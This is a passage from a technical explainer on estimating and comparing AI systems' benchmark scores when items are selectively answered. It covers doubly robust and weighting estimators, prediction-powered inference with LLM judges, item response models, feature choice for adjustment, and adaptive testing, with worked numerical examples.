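The formula contains two simpler estimators. Dropping the correction leaves the prediction estimator, which averages μ(X) over the list. Setting μ(X) to zero leaves inverse-probability weighting, which averages RY/π(X) over the list. Both also give −0.125 in the example. For A, weighting gives an estimated 72/0.8 + 16/0.4 = 130 right answers out of 200.

Prediction alone has no protection against a bad score model. If the model overstates a system's average by 0.05, so does the estimate.

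Weighting alone needs no score model, but it can be very noisy. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* splits the variance of the doubly robust estimator into two parts when the selection probabilities are known. In the present notation, the variance is

(1/n)·{Var(Y) + E[(1/π(X) − 1)(Y − μ(X))²]}.

The first part would remain even if the system had answered every item. The second part arises because some scores are missing, and it depends on the size of the residuals, the differences between the scores and their predictions. If μ is set to zero, the second part depends instead on the scores themselves, which are much larger than the residuals when most answers are right.

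If we treat the 200 items in the example as a sample from a larger pool, the standard error of B's average is 0.107 with weighting alone and 0.042 with the doubly robust formula. It would be 0.030 if B had answered every item. A common fix to weighting alone is to divide the weighted sum by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of items, which lowers the standard error to 0.046. Most of the gain in precision in this example is therefore available without a good score model.

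### Why one correct model is enough

Write μ̂ and π̂ for the estimated functions, and suppose that cross-fitting has made them independent of the item at hand. Among items with features X, the system answers a share π. Under ignorable selection, its expected score on those is μ, the same as on the rest. An item's expected contribution is therefore

μ̂ + (π/π̂)(μ − μ̂).

Subtracting the true value μ leaves the bias for items of that kind:

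(1 − π/π̂)(μ̂ − μ) = (π̂ − π)(μ̂ − μ)/π̂.

The first factor is zero if π̂ is correct, and the second is zero if μ̂ is correct, so the product is zero if either estimate is correct, provided π̂ is positive. This property is called double robustness, and its proof requires only ignorable selection and overlap.

The overall bias is the average of this product over the list. An error in the score model adds no bias on items where the selection model is accurate, and vice versa. Zeng and colleagues bound the bias by the typical error in μ̂ multiplied by the typical error in π̂, as long as π̂ stays away from zero. The interval is valid if both errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), as with the residual-on-residual estimator. Here, though, one model's error can shrink more slowly if the other model is very accurate.

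The residual-on-residual estimator can tolerate a wrong outcome model, but it still needs a correct selection model. Valentin, Detommaso and colleagues (2025) warn in *On Double Robustness in Double Machine Learning* that practitioners often overlook this. They note that one estimator in the original double machine learning paper is doubly robust, but that many implementations use Robinson's residual-on-residual estimator, which is not.

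The next table shows the results of repeating the earlier experiment with learners that understate the difference between easy and hard items. Both μ̂ and π̂ understate it to the same degree, and each entry is the bias relative to −0.125.

| Part of the easy–hard difference lost | Prediction alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.017 | 0.035 | 0.002 |
| 25% | 0.043 | 0.076 | 0.014 |
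| 50% | 0.085 | 0.123 | 0.049 |
| 100% | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.171 |

Weighting alone does worst in every row but the last, mainly because of B's 20 easy items. A 10% loss raises their estimated selection probability from 0.20 to 0.22, which lowers their weight from 5 to about 4.5. Dividing by the sum of the weights would reduce the bias in the first row from 0.035 to 0.021. In the last row neither model uses difficulty, and all three estimators return the raw lead of +0.046.

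When both models are wrong, the correction can also make the estimate worse than plain prediction. This happens on items where π̂ is less than half of π, because the factor 1 − π/π̂ then exceeds 1 in absolute value and the correction overshoots by more than the original error. An analyst whose selection model produces many very small probabilities should therefore check that model carefully before trusting the correction.

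### Which gap to report

The doubly robust average suits a reader who cares about a particular list of items. It is the appropriate estimator for a missing headline score, because a benchmark defines that score over its whole list. It also handles items that both systems answered or that neither did. The reader can also weight the items to represent a different mix of tasks. For a buyer who expects 70% of tasks to be hard, the gap in the example becomes 0.3 × (−0.05) + 0.7 × (−0.20) = −0.155.

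The overlap-weighted gap is safer when one system rarely received some kind of item. Suppose B had answered only one easy item and A had answered the other 99, with the same success rates. The standard error would then be about 0.10 for the overlap-weighted gap and 0.12 for the full-list gap, where most of the uncertainty would come from B's answer to that one item.

With the original assignment, the order is reversed, and the full-list gap is more precise (0.058) than the overlap-weighted gap (0.065). This is because the full-list gap gives more weight to easy items, whose scores vary less. Precision is therefore a weak reason to change the target when overlap is reasonable.

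### Prediction-powered inference

Evaluators of language models already use a special case of the formula under another name. In prediction-powered inference (PPI), a cheap model, often a language model acting as judge, rates all n responses, and people rate a random sample of n₁. The estimate is the average machine rating plus the average difference between human and machine ratings on the sample. Write f(X) for the machine rating, put it in place of μ(X), and set π to the constant n₁/n. The correction term becomes

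(1/n) Σ (R/π)(Y − f(X)) = (1/n₁) Σ R(Y − f(X)),

which is exactly that average difference. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, derive this equivalence, and *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) also describes PPI as the doubly robust form with a known selection probability.

Versions of PPI differ in how much they rely on machine ratings. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) estimates the average rating by adding λ times a difference to the average human rating. The difference is the average machine rating on responses without a human rating minus the average machine rating on those with one. Setting λ = 0 leaves out the machine ratings, and λ = 1 gives the original method. The doubly robust average sets λ to the share of responses without a human rating, whereas PPI++ chooses λ from the data to minimise the variance of the estimate.

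Because the evaluator set π, an inaccurate judge cannot bias the result. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that this exact unbiasedness is generally lost when π is unknown and depends on the features. The only guarantee left is then double robustness, which holds in large samples.

Song and colleagues show that a poor judge can make the original method noisier than the human ratings alone. When people rate only a small share of the responses, this happens if the variance of the judge's scores, f, exceeds twice their covariance with the human ratings, Y. They also cite a proof, for normally distributed data, that the tuned method, PPI++, is more precise than the human ratings alone only if the correlation between f and Y exceeds 1/√(n₁ − 2), where n₁ is the number of human ratings. For 50 ratings, that threshold is about 0.14.

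A good judge can greatly reduce the number of human ratings needed. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* considers a study that needs the precision of 200 human ratings and has a judge that explains 70% of the variance in those ratings. If the judge rates 2,000 responses, 65 human ratings are enough. More machine ratings would hardly help, because the study would still need at least 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60 human ratings.

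These results depend on random sampling. Suppose an evaluator applied PPI to the 200 items, using a predictor that is right on easy items but rates both systems 0.1 too high on hard ones. Half the items are hard, so the right correction to each system's average is −0.05. But only a third of the items A answered are hard, so PPI corrects A's average by −0.033, while three quarters of the items B answered are hard, so it corrects B's by −0.075. The estimated gap is then −0.083 instead of −0.125. The uncorrected predictions would have given the correct gap, because the same error affects both systems and cancels, so PPI has introduced a bias. Using the actual π(X) restores −0.125.

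### Published uses in evaluation with selected data

Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, study evaluations in which the people who rate a system's outputs differ from its users and some raters drop out. They want to estimate the average rating that a target population of raters would give to a target set of outputs, for which no human ratings exist. They have human ratings from a source population and "persona" ratings for both populations, which a language model produces when told to answer as a person with given characteristics.

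Their estimator averages predicted human ratings over the target data and adds a weighted average of the prediction errors in the source data. The weight on a completed rating is ω(X)/π(X), where π is the probability that the rater completes it and ω is the frequency of such raters and outputs in the target relative to the source. Persona ratings are only an extra input to the prediction model, so poor ones make the predictions worse but don't invalidate the method. The method assumes ignorable dropout and overlap. It also assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same output alike in both populations.

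The test used one fully synthetic dataset and two built from real conversations. PRISM contributed 1,000 conversations, with GPT-5 ratings of helpfulness from 1 to 100 used in place of human ratings. DICES contributed 300 conversations, each with 25 human ratings of harmfulness from 1 to 4. The researchers varied the mismatch between populations, the dropout rate and the quality of the persona ratings, and ran 40 trials per setting. The table gives the average absolute error and the share of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true value.

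| Estimator | PRISM error | PRISM coverage | DICES error | DICES coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the human ratings | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Weighting alone | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| Prediction alone | 0.83 | 2% | 0.05 | 4% |
| PPI++ | 1.03 | 0% | 0.06 | 1% |
| RePPI, a recalibrated PPI | 0.63 | 66% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Doubly robust, separate ω and π | 0.68 | 82% | 0.05 | 32% |
| Doubly robust, ratio learned directly | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

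When ω and π were modelled separately, the estimator's intervals covered the truth less often on DICES than RePPI's did. The features included text embeddings (lists of numbers that encode meaning), and the ratio of two functions estimated from such features is unstable. The better version fits a single function β by minimising the source average of Cβ² minus twice the target average of β, where C is 1 for a completed rating and 0 otherwise. If p_s and p_t are the densities of the features in the source and target, this minimises p_sπβ² − 2p_tβ at each X. The solution is the required weight, β = p_t/(p_sπ), and the procedure obtains it without dividing by an estimated probability.

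Even this version's coverage fell short of 95% on DICES, where its intervals were nearly twice as wide as RePPI's. It reached valid coverage on both datasets only when the simulated persona ratings had a correlation of about 0.65 or more with the human ratings. The correlations for real judges were lower, at 0.43 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-4o Mini. Several real models nevertheless gave coverage comparable to that of simulated ratings with a correlation of 0.6.

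The experiments estimate one system's average score. To compare two systems, an evaluator would apply the estimator to each and subtract one estimate from the other, but the method's designers did not test this use.

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) derives a closely related estimator for prediction models in medicine. An earlier version was presented at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop as *Double Machine Learning Evaluation Under Distribution Shift and Selection Bias*. In the paper's setting, a hospital wants to know how well a model built at another hospital will predict its own patients' outcomes. It has its patients' records but not their outcomes, and the other hospital recorded outcomes only for patients whose doctors ordered the relevant test. In benchmark terms, the evaluator has scores for a selected part of one list of items and wants the average score on a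 different list.

Their method adjusts both for which patients were tested and for the difference between hospitals. Apart from one term that vanishes as the sample grows, every term in the bias includes the error in the predicted loss (the analogue of μ here), so an accurate loss model is sufficient. If that model is wrong, the model of testing and the model of the difference between hospitals must both be right. Each added kind of selection therefore makes the weighting condition for double robustness harder to satisfy.

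Ulichney and Coston tested the estimator on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions. They trained a model at one hospital and evaluated it at three others with different patients. They used real patient features but simulated the outcomes so that they would know the true error. Their estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. A method that corrected only for the difference between hospitals became more biased as testing depended more strongly on age and other features.

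The advantage in total error, which includes noise, was less consistent. One of the two single-correction methods did about as well at one hospital, and the other did about as well at a second. At the third, the intervals were too wide to show which method was best. In further simulations, an unrecorded variable influenced both testing and outcomes, and every estimator's bias grew as that variable's influence increased.

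### Item response models

Item response models, which come from educational testing, predict missing scores without modelling selection. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes the simplest, the Rasch model, in which the log odds that a system solves an item equal the system's ability minus the item's difficulty. Fitting the model to the observed scores estimates each system's ability and each item's difficulty, which together predict every missing score.

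Such a model can estimate scores where weighting cannot. Suppose again that all 100 easy items had gone to A, with its success rates unchanged. The doubly robust formula would require dividing by zero for B, but the Rasch model can still predict B's success rate on the easy items. A's odds of success are 9 to 1 on easy items and 2 to 3 on hard ones, a ratio of 13.5. The model applies the same ratio to B, whose odds on hard items are 3 to 2, and predicts odds of 20.25 to 1 on easy items, or a success rate of 0.953. The estimated full-list gap would be −0.126.

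That is very close to the truth, but only because the example's two systems happen to fit the model. If B were tuned for hard problems, it might be careless on easy ones, and its scores on hard items would not show this.

Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, use a richer model in which items also differ in how sharply they separate strong systems from weak ones. They fit it only to the observed scores and test it on simulated matrices, by default 1,000 systems by 1,000 items, with 50 datasets per setting. When they deleted up to 80% of the scores at random, accuracy fell as more scores were missing, and their algorithm did about as well as most of the algorithms they compared it with.

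They then made scores more likely to be missing the further down and to the right they were in the matrix, and found a similar pattern. This is a mild test of feature-dependent selection because the simulation drew abilities and difficulties independently of position, so the missing scores did not belong disproportionately to weak systems or hard items. The problem is more difficult when a developer skips hard items.

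In a harsher, outcome-dependent test, Qu and colleagues picked some items at random and deleted every wrong answer to them, as if systems had declined to answer whenever they would have been wrong. They report that their algorithm still ranked the systems well and estimated the underlying scores accurately, while mirt, a standard software package, produced no estimates.

A model can use the uncensored items to rank the systems well and still estimate their average scores badly. On a censored item, every visible answer is correct, so treating the item as very easy raises the likelihood. If systems solve half of all items and a fifth of the items are censored, a model that predicts success on the censored items would estimate the average at about 0.6 instead of 0.5. The doubly robust formula does not correct this error, because selection that depends on the score itself is not ignorable.

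Item response models also need scores from many systems to estimate item difficulty well. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) mentions recent simulations of how having few systems and many items affects the estimates, and recommends checking that a method can recover known item parameters with the number of systems and items being studied.

An evaluator can combine the two approaches by using an item response model's prediction as μ(X) in the doubly robust formula. If the system answered some items of a given kind, the correction term corrects the model's errors on those items, provided the selection probabilities are right. If it answered none, there are no residuals from which to compute a correction, so the estimate for those items depends entirely on the accuracy of the item response model.

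## Which item features to adjust for

The estimators described so far take the item features X as given. Ignorable selection can hold for one list of features and fail for another, so the choice of features can matter more than the choice of learner. The rule is to adjust for whatever influences both which system got an item and how the systems would score on it, using values from before either system answered. As *Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* (2024) points out, no direct test reveals a missing influence or a feature that should have been left out, so the analyst has to justify the list using knowledge of how the items were chosen.

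| Feature | Influences selection? | Influences scores? | Adjust for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic, format | Often | Yes | Yes |
| Release date | Often, as older systems ran on older items | Yes, if older items leaked into training data | Yes |
| Difficulty for systems outside the comparison | Often | Yes | Yes |
| Details that affect scores only | No | Yes | Optional, for precision |
| Position in the item file, server load | Yes | No | No |
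| A compared system's answer length, cost or confidence | No, it arises afterwards | Often linked to them | No |

Adjusting for a feature can remove the bias from item difficulty even if the feature measures difficulty poorly. Suppose a router sends items to A or B using only its own crude difficulty rating. Among items with the same rating, the assignment is unrelated to true difficulty, so adjusting for the rating removes the bias. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) calls such a feature a complete treatment proxy. Adjusting for the rating is no longer enough if true difficulty also affects the assignment in another way, for example because staff override the router on items that look hard.

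### Features recorded too late

Anything a compared system produces while answering may contribute to the gap between the systems, so adjusting for it can hide a real difference. Suppose a coin flip assigns each item to system A or system B. A reasons at length on 80% of its items and B on 20%, and for both systems long answers are right 80% of the time and short ones 50%. A averages 0.74 and B 0.56. Adjusting for length gives a gap of zero, because the systems score equally well on answers of the same length. But A's lead of 0.18 is real and comes from reasoning at length more often.

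Adjusting for a system's reported confidence can create a gap between two equally accurate systems. Suppose systems A and B both solve 90% of easy items and 40% of hard ones, and a coin flip decides which system gets each of 100 easy and 100 hard items. A reports high confidence on all its easy items and half its hard ones, while B does so only on its easy items. Among high-confidence items, A averages 0.733 and B averages 0.90, because a third of A's high-confidence items are hard. Among the rest, both average 0.40. Adjusting for confidence would therefore put A 0.104 behind B.

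Difficulty ratings can have the same fault if they include the compared systems' own results, because the rating then contains part of the score. For example, an item that two of four other systems solved would have a recorded solve rate of 60% if A got it right and 40% if A got it wrong.

Letting a learner choose from every available column does not solve this problem. Hünermund, Louw and Caspi (2021), in *Double Machine Learning and Automated Model Selection*, simulated 1,000 observations with 100 candidate features, of which ten mattered. They used the lasso to pick features that predicted the outcome or the treatment. When the ten were common causes of both, this method did much better than picking only features that predicted the outcome. It did worse when the ten should have been left out, because it picked them for their strong correlation with the treatment.

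Adjusting for a feature that arose before the treatment can also cause bias. Suppose people discuss an item online either because A's customers often meet such tasks or because its answer key is ambiguous, and nobody records the reason. A is tested more often on tasks its customers meet, and both systems do badly on ambiguous items. If the two reasons are unrelated, the raw comparison is fair. But among discussed items, the ones A's customers rarely meet are mostly ambiguous, and B is tested on most of them. Adjusting for online discussion therefore makes A look better than it is. Statisticians call this M-bias and disagree about how often it is large enough to matter.

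### Features that affect selection only

Suppose A's server was less busy during the first half of the item file, and each half contains 50 easy and 50 hard items, so file order is unrelated to difficulty. A received 48 easy and 28 hard items in the first half, and 32 easy and 12 hard items in the second. The totals match the running example. Adjusting for difficulty alone gives the full-list gap of −0.125 with a standard error of 0.058. Adding the half of the file as a feature leaves the expected estimate unchanged but raises the standard error to about 0.070, mainly because B's performance on the 50 easy items in the first half is now estimated from only two answers.

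The same feature can increase bias if another feature, such as difficulty, was not recorded. Without difficulty, adjusting for the half of the file moves the estimated gap from its raw value of +0.046 to +0.069, further from the truth. The adjustment removes variation in the assignment that was as good as random and keeps the variation that follows difficulty. *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates* (2012) warns more generally that predicting the assignment more accurately increases any bias that remains. A highly accurate assignment model is therefore not a good sign in itself.

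An analyst often cannot tell whether a feature affects scores. In their textbook, Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend adjusting for earlier causes of the treatment, the outcome or both, except those known to affect the outcome only through the treatment.

### An imperfect difficulty label

Most benchmarks lack an exact record of difficulty. Suppose somebody labels the 200 items by hand and mislabels 20% of the easy items as hard and 20% of the hard items as easy, with errors unrelated to the assignment or the scores. Of the 80 easy items that A answered, 64 keep the right label, and 8 of its 40 hard items join them. The expected counts are:

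| Label | A answered | A right | A's average | B answered | B right | B's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 | 60.8 | 0.844 | 28 | 22.4 | 0.800 | +0.044 |
| Hard | 48 | 27.2 | 0.567 | 52 | 32.6 | 0.627 | −0.060 |

Each label covers 100 items, so the estimated full-list gap is (0.044 − 0.060)/2 = −0.008, but the true gap is −0.125. The residual-on-residual estimate shrinks from −0.140 to −0.013. A's and B's items with the same label are no longer comparable, because 89% of A's items labelled easy really are easy, compared with 57% of B's. More items or a better learner would not help, because the label is the only feature available.

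| Share mislabelled in each direction | Estimated full-list gap |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.125 |
| 5% | −0.087 |
| 10% | −0.055 |
| 20% | −0.008 |
| 30% | +0.023 |
| 50% (pure guessing) | +0.046 |

A label that is right 80% of the time has a correlation of only 0.6 with true difficulty, so it explains 36% of the variation in difficulty. Adjusting for it removes 31% of the bias. In a linear model, the share of the bias that a feature removes is at most the share of the variation in difficulty that it explains, provided that difficulty is the only source of bias and the feature is related to the assignment and the scores only through difficulty. The router's crude rating can remove all of the bias because the router assigned items by that rating, not by true difficulty.

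*On the Monotonicity of a Nondifferentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder* (Peña, 2020) proves that adjusting for such a label gives an estimate between the raw gap and the true one if both systems do at least as well on items with one label as on items with the other. The analyst can check this condition. Here both systems do better on items labelled easy, and the adjusted estimate of −0.008 lies between +0.046 and −0.125. The adjusted estimate fell between the raw and true gaps in 94% of 10,000 random simulated cases, including most of those that failed the condition, but it was usually closer to the raw gap. The condition could fail for a feature that makes items easier for A and harder for B. *On the Non-Monotonicity of a Non-Differentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder* (2021) identifies cases where the condition fails but adjusting still helps.

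An analyst who knows the labelling error rate can correct for it. Suppose the rate is 20%, and A was tested on 72 items labelled easy and 48 labelled hard. If E items were truly easy and H truly hard, then 0.8E + 0.2H = 72 and 0.2E + 0.8H = 48, which gives E = 80 and H = 40. Applying the same equations to A's right answers recovers its original totals of 72 on easy items and 16 on hard ones. The analyst can estimate the error rate by carefully relabelling a random sample of items. However, the correction magnifies sampling noise, and it requires the labelling errors to be unrelated to the assignment and the scores.

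### Difficulty from other systems' results

A more direct measure of difficulty is how other systems did on the item. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) fits a Rasch model to many language models' results to estimate the difficulty of each question. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, did the same with 172 models on 22 datasets and tested whether the estimates correct for an unbalanced choice of questions. For each dataset, they drew 50 hard and 50 easy subsets of 100 questions each, and estimated difficulty without the results of the model being tested. The model's estimated ability was consistent between the subsets and the full dataset, but its average score often differed greatly.

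Adjusting for how many other systems solved an item works better with more systems. Suppose each one solves 90% of the easy items and 40% of the hard ones in the running example, independently given difficulty. The adjustment then gives an expected full-list gap of −0.045 with three systems and −0.103 with nine, which is much closer to −0.125. Real systems often share training data and make the same mistakes, so nine of them carry less information than nine independent ones.

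A single difficulty number also doesn't capture differences between kinds of task. In Truong and colleagues' data, a model that gave each system a single ability predicted which held-out answers were right with an AUC of 0.83. (AUC is the chance that a random right answer gets a higher predicted probability than a random wrong one.) Giving each system a separate ability for each dataset raised this to 0.87. If B is unusually good at geometry and receives most of the geometry items, adjusting for general difficulty will not account for its advantage there, so topic belongs in X as well.

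### Difficulty from the text

New items have no results from other systems, but their text is available. A text embedding can capture topic, wording and format, so it is useful when users or routers choose a system by topic. It is less reliable for difficulty. Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, estimated difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models and tried to predict it for unseen questions. One set of embeddings explained 20% of the variation in difficulty on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 53% on a set of logic puzzles and none on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. Where the conditions of the linear rule above hold, adjusting for the embeddings alone would remove at most a fifth of the bias from difficulty on GSM8K. If users or routers chose a system by what the text shows, those conditions fail and the adjustment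 could remove far more of the bias.

Some of the information missing from the embeddings is about the reasoning an item requires. Cui and colleagues had a language model propose explanations of difficulty, such as whether intermediate results feed later calculations, and mark which questions fit them. Adding these marks to the embeddings raised the explained share on GSM8K by about 18 percentage points. One explanation, faulty reference answers, applied to only about 1% of the test questions, but those questions were far harder than the rest. Such a fault would show up in other systems' results even if nobody had noticed it.

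Difficulty for people is also hard to predict from a question's text. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) reports correlations between −0.04 and 0.36 for three kinds of embedding on US school test questions. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) warns that richer representations of medical exam questions may leave important variation in difficulty unexplained.

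Truong and colleagues had a more favourable result, with difficulties predicted from embeddings fitting the models' answers about as well as difficulties estimated directly from those answers. They judged this approach partly by how well the predictions recovered each model's overall ability, a measure in which errors on individual questions can cancel. In a comparison of A and B, the errors do not cancel if whoever assigned the items could see difficulty that the embedding missed.

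### Subtracting predictable features from a score

An automatic score may reward surface features such as length, so evaluators predict the score from those features and subtract the prediction. In *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, Weon and Kang (2026) did this with cross-fitting, as in double machine learning, and examined whether the remaining score was a better measurement.

The correction worked in one respect in an experiment that controlled the surface features directly. The experiment used 353 programming problems with four solutions each: correct or buggy, with or without added comments. Unit tests determined which solutions were correct. A reward model, which scores how good a response is, gave commented code an extra 0.083 when it was correct and 0.154 when it was buggy. Subtracting the correction changed these effects to −0.041 and 0.035, with intervals that included zero,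 but changed the score difference between correct and buggy code by less than 0.01. The correction succeeded here because the design made comments equally common in correct and buggy code. It did not transfer reliably to other styles of comment, and correcting for length alone made the effect of added comments several times larger.

The results were worse on existing data. One test measured how well a score separated sentences that contained the answer from those that did not in SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. The subtraction raised the AUC from 0.706 to 0.882 on cases where surface features alone gave the wrong prediction, but lowered it from 0.932 to 0.836 over all cases. In every existing-data setting where the subtraction improved results on such cases, overall agreement with the labels fell. The surface features included how many words a sentence shared with the question, which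 may be a real sign of relevance. Weon and Kang conclude that removing a score's correlation with surface features does not show that the score is valid.

Weon and Kang residualise only the score, mostly on features of the answer, whereas the comparison of A and B residualises both the score and the assignment on features of the item. The loss of overall agreement they measured therefore does not directly apply here, although residualising on answer length would risk a similar loss.

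Their conclusion about correlation does hold here. When 20% of the difficulty labels are wrong, the score and assignment residuals both average exactly zero within each label, but the residual-on-residual estimate is off by 0.127.

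## Items chosen by the evaluator with known probabilities

An evaluator who selects items at random avoids most of these arguments about features. The evaluator sets and records each item's selection probability before the draw, so π(X) doesn't have to be estimated. A poor score model then makes the doubly robust average noisier but doesn't bias it. The same holds when the evaluator randomly assigns each item to A or B with known probability m(X).

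If both systems are available, the evaluator should normally draw one set of items and give it to both. In the running example, giving each system its own random 50 items leaves a standard error of about 0.090 for the gap. Giving both the same 50 lowers it to 0.079, because a draw with too many easy items flatters both systems. (This assumes that their answers are unrelated once difficulty is known.)

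The probabilities need not be equal. For a given expected number of items, the doubly robust average is most precise when π(X) is proportional to the typical size of the prediction error. For a right-or-wrong item with an accurate predicted score μ, that size is √(μ(1 − μ)), which is 0.5 when μ is 0.5 and about 0.1 when μ is 0.99. Even an item that the system will almost surely solve should therefore be chosen about a fifth as often as one it has an even chance of solving.

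### Adaptive testing

Adaptive tests choose items for a different purpose, which is to estimate a system's ability in an item response model such as the Rasch model. *Efficiency*, another chapter of the Stanford textbook on AI measurement, sets out the procedure as a loop:

1. Pick the item that would be most informative at the current ability estimate.
2. Give it to the system and record the score.
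3. Update the ability estimate.
4. Stop if a stopping rule is met. Otherwise return to step 1.

In the Rasch model, an item's information is P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the system solves it. Information peaks at 0.25, when the item's difficulty equals the system's ability. Suppose the evaluator starts from a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and uses the most probable ability as the estimate. The first item has difficulty 0. A right answer raises the estimate to 0.40, so the next item has difficulty 0.40. A right answer to that item raises the estimate to 0.74, while a wrong answer lowers it from 0.40 to 0.07.

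The loop needs fewer items than random selection. One stopping rule in *Efficiency* ends the test when the standard error of the ability estimate falls to 0.3. If every item's difficulty exactly matches the system's ability, the test reaches that point after 45 answers. For a system of ability 0, a test with items drawn at random from a pool with difficulties spread evenly between −3 and 3 would take about 74. The loop requires known item difficulties, however, so a new benchmark needs a pilot with other systems first.

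The plain average score is useless for comparing systems after such a test, because each system keeps getting items that it solves about half the time. The table shows the expected scores of two systems on items from the same evenly spread pool.

| How items are chosen | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| Probability proportional to information | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
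| Always the most informative item | about 0.50 | about 0.50 | about 0 |

The ability estimates don't have this problem, because the test picks each item using only answers already on record. Fitting the Rasch model to those answers is therefore still valid, and the fitted model can predict each system's average over the pool. But this estimate relies on the model's predictions alone, so it is only as accurate as the Rasch model.

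### Keeping overlap

Checking the model requires answers to items of every kind. If the test always picks the best item, each item's probability of being chosen is 0 or 1 given the answers so far. A strong system never gets an easy item once the estimate of its ability has settled, so overlap fails and inverse probability weighting is impossible.

A simple remedy is to pick the most informative item 90% of the time and a random item from the pool otherwise. In a pool of 200, every item then has a probability of at least 0.0005 on each draw, compared with 0.005 under uniform sampling, so no answer gets more than ten times its weight in a simple random sample. This restores overlap, but an estimate of the pool average has about ten times the variance it would have with a simple random sample of the same size, because nearly all the information about most of the pool comes from a tenth of the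 draws.

Drawing each item with probability proportional to its information gives less extreme weights. For a system of ability 0, the largest weight in the evenly spread pool is about 3.3. But adaptive testing mainly helps with estimating ability, and this rule estimates the pool average no better than uniform sampling does. When the score model is right, the two have exactly the same variance, and the square-root rule improves on both by about 6%.

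Randomising seems to do little harm for that purpose. *Bayesian information theoretic model-averaging stochastic item selection for computer adaptive testing* (2025) tested a randomised rule on the eight item response models of a work-disability questionnaire. The rule spread use more evenly across the items without a loss of accuracy or efficiency. However, the questionnaire was for people, and the paper addressed the overuse of items rather than weighting.

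### When the probabilities depend on earlier answers

Adaptive choice can bias an average even when all the items are equally hard. Suppose a system solves half the items on a topic. The evaluator gives it one item, then three more only if the first answer is right. Half the time, the first answer is wrong and the topic average is 0. The other half, the system solves 1.5 of the three additional items on average, so the mean topic average is (1 + 1.5)/4 = 0.625. The expected topic average is therefore about 0.31, although the true rate is 0.50.

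Now suppose the evaluator also continues after a wrong answer with probability 0.2. The estimate divides each later score by the probability of continuing when the evaluator made that decision (1 after a right answer, 0.2 after a wrong one), counts unseen scores as zero and averages over all four items. Its expected value is 0.50. The evaluator knows both probabilities but not the overall chance of seeing a later item, because that depends on the system's success rate, which the test is meant to measure.

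The doubly robust version works in the same way. Let q_t(i) be the probability of picking item i on draw t, and let μ_t(i) be its predicted score, both fixed before the draw. If draw t picks item i from a pool of N items, its contribution is

(1/N)·Σ_j μ_t(j) + (Y_i − μ_t(i)) / (N·q_t(i)).

Each step's expected contribution is the system's true average over the pool, because q_t(i) and the predictions cancel when averaged over the possible draws. This holds whatever the earlier answers were, provided that q_t(i) is positive for every item. If the test never repeats an item, answered items have zero probability of being drawn again. This introduces no bias if the evaluator replaces their predictions with their actual scores, since their prediction errors are then zero. The final estimate is the average of the contributions.

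The predictions for draw t must come from earlier answers or from other systems. This rule replaces cross-fitting with random folds, which is unsafe here because an early answer influences which items come later. The contributions are also no longer independent, but each is right on average given everything before it. A normal interval can therefore still be valid in large samples, as long as the weights stay bounded and the variance stabilizes.

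*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) applies this idea to benchmarks. Its method predicts a new system's answers with a factor model fitted to older systems, and draws each question from a distribution that it updates as answers arrive. The paper does not assume that the factor model is correct, since newer systems may not resemble older ones. It computes the interval in a separate step that treats the questions as a fixed list and does not rely on the factor model.

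Ignoring the probabilities can make confidence intervals unreliable. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) compares ten language models by human preference, choosing pairs adaptively, and computes nominal 90% intervals for each model's win rate. As the exploration rate (the share of pairs chosen at random) fell, only the two estimators with inverse probability weighting kept their coverage. Of these, PP-Rank, which combines human preferences with those of an AI judge, gave narrower intervals at every exploration rate than the estimator that used human preferences alone.

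An ordinary 95% interval is valid only at a sample size fixed in advance, so its guarantee doesn't hold if the evaluator checks it after every answer and stops when it looks narrow enough. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses confidence sequences, which are series of intervals that all contain the true value simultaneously with the stated probability. The evaluator actively picks questions from a fixed benchmark and may stop at any time. The method estimates one system's average, so a comparison would need a sequence for each system or one for the difference.

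Updating in batches is simpler. The evaluator runs the first batch with fixed probabilities, then uses the results of each batch to set the probabilities for the next. Li and Owen (2024), in *Double machine learning and design in batch adaptive experiments*, derive the double machine learning estimator for this design. They show that, in large samples, pooling information across batches gives a better estimate than estimating the effect in each batch and combining the results. Their theory covers experiments in general and requires large batches, so it is only a guide for a benchmark of a few hundred items.

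### The textbook simulation

Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, simulate selection of this kind. They create 50 systems with abilities drawn from a standard normal distribution and a pool of 200 items with difficulties from −3 to 3. Each system answers 30 items, and they repeat the simulation 500 times. They compare four estimators of the average over the pool: the plain average, prediction from the Rasch model, inverse weighting and the doubly robust estimator. These details are from the March 2026 version. Truong and Koyejo have since reorganised the book, so the code may have changed. The June 30, 2026 edition has the causal material in a chapter called *Intervention*.

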